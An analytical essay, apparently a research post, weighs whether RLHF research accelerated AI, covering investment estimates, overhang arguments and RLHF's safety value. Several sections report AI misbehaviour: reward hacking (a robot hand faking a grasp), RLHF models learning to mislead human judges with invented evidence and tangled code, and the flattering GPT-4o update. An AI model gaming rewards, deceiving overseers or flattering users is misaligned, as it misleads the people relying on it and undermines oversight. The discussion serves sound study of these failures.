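Habryka put a number on the effect early in 2023. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. (That this is also the size of Microsoft's reported investment seems to be a coincidence. Habryka expected most of the increase to come inside Google and across the wider industry.)

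Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. He listed other things that had moved AI investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, Google's leadership decisions and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He argued that if each of them got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain.

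Habryka answered with a rough estimate that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organizations and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could easily swing by 50% from year to year, and that the success or failure of products explained about half of that swing, or $50 to $125 billion. ChatGPT, by far the biggest AI product in years, would have to account for only 8 to 20% of that amount to have changed investment by $10 billion.

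Christiano then withdrew part of his objection, because the variances from independent causes must add up to 100% of the total, but their effects need not. Suppose investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter pointed out that credit can also overlap: if a company would have failed had either of its two founders been missing, each founder is responsible for all of its success.

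Christiano was happy to accept $10 billion once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and he took it to be an increase of 2 to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole.

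Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly toward building AGI, and he weighted it three to five times as heavily as average AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had sped up the race enormously, and for early investment attracting more. When the UBS figure came out, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

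Neither of them wrote down a formula, but a simple one shows what drives the answer. If progress is proportional to investment, then

weeks gained = 52 × (extra investment / total yearly investment) × w × s

where w is how much an extra dollar speeds up AGI compared with an average one, and s is RLHF's share of the effect. The table starts from Habryka's $10 billion and a total of $350 billion, the middle of his range.

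| Assumptions | Weeks gained |
|---|---|
| $10 billion extra for one year, w = 1, s = 1 | 1.5 |
| The same, with total investment of $200 billion | 2.6 |
| The same, with total investment of $500 billion | 1.0 |
| $350 billion total, w = 4 | 5.9 |
| w = 4, and RLHF responsible for half | 3.0 |
| w = 4, RLHF responsible for a tenth | 0.6 |
| w = 4, RLHF responsible for half, and the extra money would have come 3.5 months later anyway | 0.9 |
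| w = 4, RLHF responsible for half, and the extra money would have come two years later | 5.9 |

Habryka and Christiano argued at length about the total, but it changes the answer by only a factor of 2.5 across Habryka's whole range. The weight w, which is the effect of extra money relative to average money, matters more, and they disagreed about whether it is above or below 1. With w = 1, an increase of 2 to 5% for one year gives a speedup of 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano's answer was under a week, so he must have assumed that extra money does less than average money, as it would if returns diminish. Habryka assumed it does several times more. Both can be partly right, since new money could go to exactly the right companies and still have less effect because good researchers are scarce.

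Habryka estimates that ChatGPT sped up the AI race by 8 to 16 weeks. He thinks RLHF deserves at least half the credit, so its share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT is 1 to 4 weeks, and on his view RLHF's share of that is probably days, since supervised fine-tuning was a close substitute.

### What the investment figures show

Habryka's guess of $100 billion for investment in start-ups was close. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* counted about $96 billion of private investment in AI companies worldwide in 2023. The total had fallen from about $103 billion in 2022, but funding for generative AI, the systems that produce text and images, rose about eightfold to $25 billion. That increase of about $22 billion is twice Habryka's figure for ChatGPT's whole effect, though image generators and GPT-4 must account for some of it. Since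 the total fell, some investors were evidently moving money from other kinds of AI to the companies that train large models. That supports Habryka's decision to give the new money extra weight.

His guess for spending inside large companies is harder to check because they don't report AI spending separately. One commenter thought it far too high. He reasoned that if four companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. He suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. With $100 billion for start-ups added, ChatGPT's share would then rise to nearly 7%, or $10 billion out of $150 billion.

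In 2023, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $150 billion on buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, about the same as in 2022. The boom came later, with spending reaching $410 billion in 2025 and about $725 billion planned for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*).

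These figures are consistent with a modest effect in ChatGPT's first year. They also suggest that $10 billion is much too low if ChatGPT set off the boom, since even 5% of the investment planned for 2026 would be $36 billion. The effect in weeks grows more slowly than the effect in dollars because total investment has grown too. With w = 1 in the formula, 5% of a year's investment is worth 2.6 weeks whether the total is $200 billion or $725 billion. If ChatGPT raised investment by 5% in each of four years, it would have sped up the AI race by about ten weeks. But crediting the first ChatGPT with a rise in investment makes less sense the further one gets from 2022, because later models would have attracted money on their own.

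Christiano later added a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in which he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, though not the top ten. He guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and cut the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. These two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He conceded that this is in some sense a big acceleration.

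The estimate of a few days covers one person's work, so it doesn't contradict Habryka's estimate of weeks for a product that many people built. The work of Irving, Leike, Lowe and Schulman would need separate estimates. Christiano also argues in his footnote that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week does no major harm. Very little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018, so losing a week of it made little difference.

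### Who else would have done it

Christiano's remaining complaint about the $10 billion figure was that it did not account for replaceability, the extent to which others would have done the same work anyway, and how soon. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment happened earlier as a result, and how much earlier. The answer differs for the launch of ChatGPT and for RLHF.

ChatGPT's launch probably came only months early. Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (New York Times, 2023) reports that OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release in early 2023. Executives decided to release a chatbot on the older model first, partly because some feared that a rival would release one before GPT-4 came out. Anthropic could have been that rival. *What just happened?* credits the company with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT, and a commenter cites an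 interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic held back for fear of speeding up the race. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. Christiano thought that GPT-4's release, if nothing earlier, would probably have shown the public how good language models had become.

This doesn't settle the matter for RLHF, because OpenAI and Anthropic also used RLHF to train GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano argued that someone was always going to use RLHF. He thought Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would pretty obviously have used RLHF or something equally good. If others had not adopted RLHF, Christiano thought, it would have been because some hackier method worked just as well.

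Habryka was unimpressed by this example, since he considers Schulman safety-motivated too. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no close link to Christiano's circle. By his account, a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities-focused lab setting up RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. (The gap was in fact nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.)

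DeepMind had used RLHF on Sparrow, which it presented in September 2022, but this is weak evidence of independent discovery because Irving, who led the work, had come from OpenAI. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to GPT-2 and favoured training agents in virtual worlds. Irving's arrival shifted the company towards language models, and in 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, started work on its first large one, Gopher. Ngo concludes that at each of the leading companies, the "someone else" who would have built ChatGPT was another researcher who claimed to be motivated by alignment. If these researchers had agreed to wait, the usual excuse that a rival would do it would have been much weaker.

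People outside this circle were working on similar methods, however. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) trained chatbots on signs that people were enjoying a conversation, with a penalty, much like RLHF's, for straying from the original model. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao et al., 2019) learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and then trained a summarizer on it. Neither project came from OpenAI. Both used small models and neither led to a mass-market product, but they make it unlikely that the idea would have stayed undiscovered for long.

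Companies also moved fast once they knew that chatbots sold. Meta released Llama 2, a set of openly available models trained with RLHF, less than eight months after ChatGPT. Meta had a published method to follow and a proven market, so a company with neither would have needed at least as long. And a popular chatbot might not have needed RLHF. Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google engineers, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that people seemed impressed with them, though nobody in the thread knew how the company had trained them.

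This evidence suggests that RLHF would have reached products a year or two later without the alignment researchers. That is only a guess, but a few weeks seems too short given that other companies left the method alone for years, and a decade seems too long given the academic work. With a delay of two years and Habryka's other assumptions, the last row of the table gives about six weeks.

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work also deserves less credit for helping safety. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. If companies would have adopted RLHF as soon as it mattered commercially, the early work sped up safety research by years and commercial development by much less. This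 argument is coherent, but it requires companies to notice RLHF's commercial value by themselves, and ChatGPT made that value obvious. Habryka also recalled that people defending RLHF before ChatGPT had called it plausible or likely that no one else would do the work. If they use that claim to credit the work with its benefits, they also have to apply it to the harms.

Christiano thinks the better argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models at all. *What just happened?* provides some support for this. Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, largely on the grounds that stronger models would help alignment research. (Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this inside OpenAI.) Without that scaling, RLHF would have had no strong model to turn into a product. Some of the acceleration that critics blame on RLHF may therefore have come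 from the decision to scale, which safety-minded people also made.

### The overhang defence

Christiano has another defence of RLHF that applies even if it did bring investment forward. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of unused potential, such as unspent money or unnoticed capability, that could later be used up in a sudden jump. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then changed their minds and spent heavily all at once. Christiano would much rather that the training run for the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because it is harder to follow a $10 billion run with one ten times larger. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so he wants that period to be long.

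Suppose that models become good enough for serious safety research when a training run costs ten times what it costs at the start, and become dangerous at a hundred times. If spending doubles every year, these points come after 3.3 and 6.6 years. Suppose instead that the boom starts four years later but spending then quadruples every year, because investors have money waiting and are in a hurry. The same points come after 5.7 and 7.3 years. The four-year delay postpones the danger by only eight months and cuts the time for serious research from 3.3 years to 1.7. But if spending only doubles each year after the late start, the danger comes after 10.6 years and the research period is still 3.3 years. So the argument depends on how much faster spending would have grown after a late start. Christiano thinks the catching up would cancel most of the benefit of delay, but he has no measurement of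 it.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that people could use this argument to excuse speeding up anything. He writes that in the simplest model of progress, things take time, so doing something earlier lets people do more later. A bottleneck elsewhere could prevent that, but safety-minded people cited overhangs to defend faster algorithms, more investment, and better public understanding of what AI could do, each time assuming that some other input would hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always whatever no safety researcher has yet decided to work on. Ngo also remembers Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. He later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

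The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining limit, and Ngo thinks events have undermined that as well. He cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of the growth of the US economy in the first nine months of 2025. He adds that many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress explodes without more chips. If they are right, those who hurried AI along to avoid a hardware overhang were bringing that explosion closer. (Ngo himself doesn't expect one.)

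Several commenters thought Ngo had missed the point. One wrote that everyone had always agreed that working on capabilities now brings powerful AI sooner. The argument, they said, was that progress at a given level of capability should be slower if the world reaches that level with fewer chips. The same would hold for a software explosion, which would also run on fewer chips. Another commenter agreed, but said the timing looks close to the worst possible because the explosion now seems most likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware. Someone who had long found the argument extremely convincing conceded that recent events were reasonable evidence against it. He doubted that delaying the boom by four years would have made AI progress much faster afterwards.

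For RLHF, the weakest part of the defence is its assumption that hardware growth doesn't depend on products, since much of the investment that successful products attract goes into chips. One commenter who defended the overhang argument granted that impressive demonstrations of AI could undermine it by drawing more money into hardware. The spending figures suggest that this happened. The four companies' capital spending was about $150 billion in 2023 and is planned to reach $725 billion in 2026, which is growth of nearly 70% a year. Spending might have grown even faster after a later start, though nobody can check that. But an early start was supposed to make growth more gradual, and these figures already show very rapid growth. The defence still works for unnoticed capability, because language models were better than people realised in 2022 and ChatGPT made people aware of this before the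 models became more dangerous.

### More competitors

ChatGPT also increased the number of organizations trying to build powerful AI, which estimates of the speedup in weeks leave out. Habryka worried about this at least as much as the timing, and Christiano suggested it might matter more. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that Microsoft and Google racing towards AGI was among his least favourite ways for things to go. He thought both were less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI companies, and expected regulation to be much harder once both had committed themselves.

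An extra competitor can do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI development. If three companies could each release a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back in a given year, the chance that all three hold back is 73%. With six companies it is 53%, and any agreement to slow down needs the consent of six companies instead of three. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but competition may well make each less likely to hold back. Google's change of policy on LaMDA looks like an example.

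The number of competitors grew, with xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all founded in 2023. But GPT-4 also came out that year, and some of their founders would probably have started AI companies anyway, so it is hard to say how many of the new companies were started because of ChatGPT, let alone because of RLHF.

It is also unclear whether RLHF's commercial success was bad for regulation. Another commenter replied to Habryka that large companies often favour rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and that a series of unsettling AI products might make the public more willing to support regulation. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention as well as new competitors, and a later, quieter start might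 have delayed both.

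## What RLHF did for safety

The fourth premise is that RLHF did more harm by speeding up AI than good by making it safer. Estimates of the speedup range from days to a couple of months, and RLHF may also have attracted more competitors. The benefits are harder to quantify. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano claims four. He meant RLHF as a first step towards working on harder problems, and none of the four benefits is that it would make a very powerful system safe.

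### Four claimed benefits

Christiano argues that it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before anyone has fixed the basic ones. In 2017, a researcher who worried about AI systems deceiving their overseers had to explain that RLHF wouldn't prevent it, before anyone had made RLHF practical or observed such deception. Few people found this compelling. The audience is much larger now. Eight months after ChatGPT's launch, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 32-author survey of RLHF's flaws. But this growth in interest isn't all due to RLHF, since any popular chatbot would have given researchers plenty of faults to study.

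The second benefit is that researchers can observe failures instead of guessing at them. Christiano thinks the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously and that people learn more from building a system. Casper and colleagues recount an early example in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The people rating it saw only a flat image, so the hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it only appeared to reach the object.

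Later experiments measured this kind of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what people wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had one large reward model play the part of the human raters and trained smaller ones on its judgments. They then trained language models against the smaller ones. If d is the square root of the average of ln[π_new / π_start], the quantity that RLHF's penalty holds down, the true score rose by roughly

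d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. If α is three times β, the peak comes at about 7.4, and at about 20 the model is no better than when it started. People had predicted this pattern long before, but a prediction could not tell a developer when to stop training.

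Christiano's third claim, that more ambitious proposals reuse RLHF's parts, has held up well. Anthropic's Constitutional AI keeps the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but an AI system judges harmfulness using written principles. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used RLHF to train a model that criticizes code. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human experts 63% of the time. Debate has also produced results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people who couldn't read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after following a debate between two AI systems, compared with 60% without a debate.

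However, the timing of these results weakens Christiano's case, as he acknowledges in the comments on his post. Most of the follow-up work went poorly on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by about a factor of 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something better suited to small models in the meantime. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. It also weakens the first benefit, because the point of solving the basic problem early was to get started on the next one.

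The last benefit is practical skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thinks these dismissals show little experience of getting things to work, and that some of the plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He fears that a safety community that avoided everything commercially useful would do no engineering, and would then botch whatever solution it found. Several people from the early RLHF work went on to senior safety posts, including Irving, who became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. But the same skills also went into ChatGPT, so this benefit is hard to separate from the harm.

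### Objections and replies

RLHF trains a model to stop doing things that look bad. Critics worry that it leaves in place bad behaviour that looks fine, while removing the symptoms that would have alerted people to it. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see faults it might hide. They can also train with a weak overseer, such as a rater in a hurry, and have a stronger one check the results. This gives them realistic examples of the failure he most wants to study, in which a model learns to mislead its overseer. His reply is a good one for people with access to the training process, but it doesn't help a user or regulator who sees only the finished product.

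Critics also say that an easy way to cover up problems gives developers a false sense of security, so they never look for a deeper fix. Christiano thinks this is far too optimistic about what developers would do otherwise. He expects that without RLHF they would first try many cruder patches, or adopt RLHF once they ran into the problem. This seems right about companies with a product to ship. But RLHF can also create false security through the way reward models are tested. As Casper and colleagues point out, developers usually test a reward model by training a system on it and asking people to rate the results. The training and the test then both depend on human approval, so raters are likely to miss the same faults in both. A held-out test would need some other standard, such as answers that experts have checked without a time limit.

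A third objection is that RLHF is less safe than imitation. A model that only predicts text should behave roughly like the people who wrote the text. One commenter on Christiano's post valued this property and thought RLHF destroyed it, because making a model politer also changes everything connected to politeness in its picture of the world, with effects that are hard to foresee. Christiano answered that almost all of these differences already appear after supervised fine-tuning, and the commenter agreed that the objection applied to both methods. Christiano also thought that getting more useful work out of a pure predictor could require prompts like "there is a future AGI generating this text", which he considered radically less safe than imitating demonstrations in a lab.

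Christiano did accept one version of the worry, that a model trained with RLHF will likely try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if, in his extreme example, that means driving them insane to get a good rating. Another commenter argued that imitation at least has a clear objective and huge amounts of data, whereas ratings are scarce and biased. Christiano replied that developers know exactly what score they trained each model on, but don't know what the model itself is aiming at in either case. He suspects that RLHF is no more dangerous than imitation for a given level of usefulness, but says he is uncertain and that the question needs experiments. RLHF does have at least one measured drawback. OpenAI found that it made GPT-4's confidence in its answers a worse guide to whether they were correct.

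The most serious objection is that the whole approach cannot scale to systems much more capable than people. Christiano grants that this would be a powerful argument if true, since a first step has little value if it leads nowhere. Current systems provide some evidence for it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. AI assistants could help people find more errors, but then someone has to ensure the assistants are trustworthy.

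Christiano finds three weak points in the argument. First, almost all the difficulties arise only once systems exceed human level by some unknown margin. Second, it is an open empirical question whether a model would learn to behave well only until it could get away with something else. He thinks existing arguments could justify a probability of 50% but not 90%. Third, people may find fundamental improvements to RLHF. His view is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it looks, because they call a limitation fundamental if a method that overcame it would no longer count as RLHF, and Christiano always intended to move on to other methods. The real disagreement is about whether those methods will work.

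### Wrong answers that convince people

If RLHF rewards approval, it could make models better at seeming right without making them right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They hired 35 judges through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to read the passage and the argument and decide which answer was correct. The judges earned twice as much if they were right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

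Wen and colleagues used small models of about 7 billion parameters and sampled 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and another on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. The judges didn't know which answers came from a model trained with RLHF.

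| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often judges approved answers (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, judges choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence in the reading task, and in the programming task they wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but still failed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less.

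In a much less alarming follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) checked the code and found that the reading model was given only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. They estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models were not given any of the passage. The reading model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so about all the reading model could learn was to sound persuasive.

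Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using the full passages, a newer model that could read them, and a prompt asking it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but Wen and colleagues' paper had not mentioned the limit, and its own judges did have the passage.

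Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. If RLHF made them as convincing as Wen and colleagues found, judges would accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch. Before RLHF, 51% of answers would be wrong and judges would accept 46.7% of those, or about 24% of all answers. Afterwards, 28% would be wrong and judges would accept 70.2% of those, or about 20% of all answers. The programming result is also in doubt because the model saw only part of the problem in roughly a third of cases, but nobody has rerun that experiment.

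The original study is thus good evidence that RLHF produces persuasive errors when neither the model nor the reward model has access to the facts, but weak evidence about RLHF done well. Chandna and colleagues still think the general danger is real, and add that it has already appeared in commercial products that companies trained on feedback from users instead of paid raters.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

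OpenAI described one such case in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This counts against training on users' immediate reactions more than against reinforcement learning in general. Casper and colleagues had noted two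 years earlier that models flatter people even before RLHF, and that RLHF sometimes makes it worse.

The testing failed in a way that fits the worry about false security. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same signal it had just added to training, so the result was hardly independent. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. It has since promised to test for flattery before releases and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

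### Same facts, opposite signs

People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether RLHF was worth it. The benefit depends first on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, companies will manage without much early research, and if it is close to impossible, better feedback won't save anyone. RLHF research helps most in between. It also matters whether lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones. The cost depends on what people would do with extra time. A simple way to combine these is

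net benefit = h · c · g − t · v

where h is the chance that alignment is in the middle range, c is the chance that the lessons carry over, and g is how much the research then reduces the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points. On the cost side, t is the speedup in weeks and v is the reduction in risk from a week's delay.

Suppose two readers, Ann and Ben, accept every fact in the studies above. They agree that RLHF sped up AI by six weeks and that the research would cut the risk by two points if it carried over. All the numbers are invented.

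| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is in the middle range (h) | 50% | 20% |
| Lessons carry over (c) | 60% | 20% |
| Value of a week's delay (v) | 0.02 points | 0.05 points |
| Benefit | 0.60 points | 0.08 points |
| Cost | 0.12 points | 0.30 points |
| Net | +0.48 points | −0.22 points |

Ann views GPT-4o as a case where the company found a fault within days, worked out a likely cause and added a test for it. Ben emphasizes that the model passed every formal test, and that people caught the fault only because flattery is easy to notice. He expects a much stronger system to have faults that are harder to notice, and doubts that anyone could simply switch back to the old version. He also values extra time more than Ann does, because he hopes for progress in theory or an agreement between governments. Ann values it less because, like Christiano, she expects most useful safety work to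 come later. Christiano also thinks it unwise to delay AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want, which he compares to keeping taxes needlessly painful so that voters will oppose new ones.

If Ann or Ben adopted any one of the other's three numbers, Ann's total would still be positive and Ben's would still be negative. This may be why few people have changed sides despite years of argument.

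Even on Ann's assumptions, the figures for RLHF as a whole are little help in judging a particular project. Christiano tentatively expects further work on RLHF to be net positive, though not automatically, and he names the kinds he finds most promising. They include preventing failures too rare to show up in training data, getting correct answers where overseers can't judge them, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. He would also like researchers to produce small, controlled examples of the failures that could eventually be catastrophic. Much of the work that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use would fall outside these categories.

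## Whether the effect could have been foreseen

Ann and Ben judged RLHF by its results. Someone choosing an interpretability project today can't yet know its results, so the precedent helps them only if the people who developed RLHF could have foreseen its commercial effect. If they couldn't, RLHF may have been a reasonable bet that went badly. The precedent would then show that safety research sometimes has harmful side effects, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which research will have them.

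OpenAI's researchers also made more than one decision about using RLHF. They used it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, on language models by 2019, in a commercial product by early 2022 and in a free chatbot that November. They knew more each time, so the effect could have been impossible to foresee at the start and fairly obvious by the end.

### If it were worth money, someone would be doing it

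In his comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Habryka recalls an argument he had heard before ChatGPT. It held that RLHF probably wasn't a bottleneck to commercialization, because if it were, more people who cared about capability would have been working on it. Habryka remembers hearing this from Christiano, but warns that he may have the details wrong.

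The argument is sometimes a good one. Let p be the probability that a method would remove a bottleneck, before anyone checks who is working on it. Let q be the chance that capability researchers would have noticed by now and started work if it did. If none of them has, the probability falls to

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

With an invented starting probability of 30%, the result depends heavily on q.

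| Chance that they would have noticed a real bottleneck (q) | Probability of a bottleneck, given that none of them is working on it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

Neglect is strong evidence when plenty of people with a profit motive have looked at a method, and almost worthless when they haven't.

For RLHF, q was probably low. Christiano worked on it in 2017 because most machine learning researchers had dismissed training on human judgments as too expensive. If they did so without trying it, their lack of interest is very weak evidence about its value. It is hard to argue both that a field overlooked a method and that the field's neglect shows the method would not be profitable.

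Neglect of RLHF became a little more informative after the 2017 paper showed that the expense was manageable. But no language model was good enough to sell widely, with or without RLHF, until GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, and very few companies had such a model afterwards. At OpenAI, the alignment team was already working on RLHF, so a colleague who saw its commercial value could use the team's work and had no reason to start a rival project.

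By the end of 2021 the premise was doubtful too. Schulman was training WebGPT on human preferences, and Google was paying people to rate LaMDA's answers and using the ratings to filter the model's output. The premise still holds if Schulman counts as a safety researcher, as Habryka says he does, and Google's method doesn't count as RLHF. But if everyone who adopts the method counts as a safety researcher, the test can never give a warning.

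Christiano has a better argument for expecting little harm. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra person adds less to progress than the last, so their accidental contribution should be a small part of the total. He allows that the details of a particular case can overturn this, but thinks most people who make the accusation haven't looked at the details realistically. One commenter objected that most of the machine learning field isn't trying to build AGI either, so a headcount understates what a small group with that goal can do.

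Christiano's argument seems right about the typical project. But suppose that 100 safety projects together speed AI up by 50 days, and that one of them accounts for 40. The typical project then speeds AI up by about a tenth of a day, and we can identify the project with the large effect only from the details of the projects, not from the average.

### What people had written before ChatGPT

Critics had worried since OpenAI's founding that it would start a race. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* came out in 2015 and Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI Makes Humanity Less Safe* in early 2017. Both predate the first modern RLHF paper, so they were warnings about the company rather than the method. Habryka says he began warning about the method around 2021, but his 2023 account of those warnings and the replies to them is from memory.

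The RLHF papers are a better record. In the 2017 paper, the researchers already hoped to widen the uses of reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues called reward learning for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks".

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, provided the first strong measurement in 2020. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times the size. Ngo wrongly took the InstructGPT result to be this kind of comparison. The 2020 result was public more than two years before ChatGPT.

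By 2022 OpenAI was describing the benefit in commercial terms. In January it made InstructGPT the default model for its customers and called this the first use of its alignment research in its product. In March, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers' tasks.

Some insiders also had reason to expect more than the published results showed. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei wrote an unreleased document around 2018 arguing that large amounts of computing power would be enough to reach AGI. Leike gave a talk at DeepMind in 2019 arguing that AGI was about six years away. Anyone who believed this should have expected that a method for making such systems do what people want would be worth a lot of money. Most researchers didn't believe it, so the people doing the work could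 foresee the effect more easily than the rest of the field could.

None of this amounts to a prediction that ChatGPT would reach 100 million users in two months. In 2018, only someone who believed in rapid scaling could have seen that RLHF might sell. From late 2020, published results on summarization showed that it made language models more useful, and by early 2022 OpenAI was saying so itself, but the size of the reaction was still unpredictable.

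### Ngo's charge of stretched arguments

Ngo mostly blames motives. He argues in *What just happened?* that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic fell into what he calls "pragmatic alignment", accepting almost any argument that a project would help AI go well and almost never challenging a bad one. The future could go so many ways that researchers can nearly always find one in which their project helps, and money, prestige or a wish to matter can determine which one they dwell on. Any colleagues who noticed were too afraid of criticizing powerful people, or too charitable, to say so.

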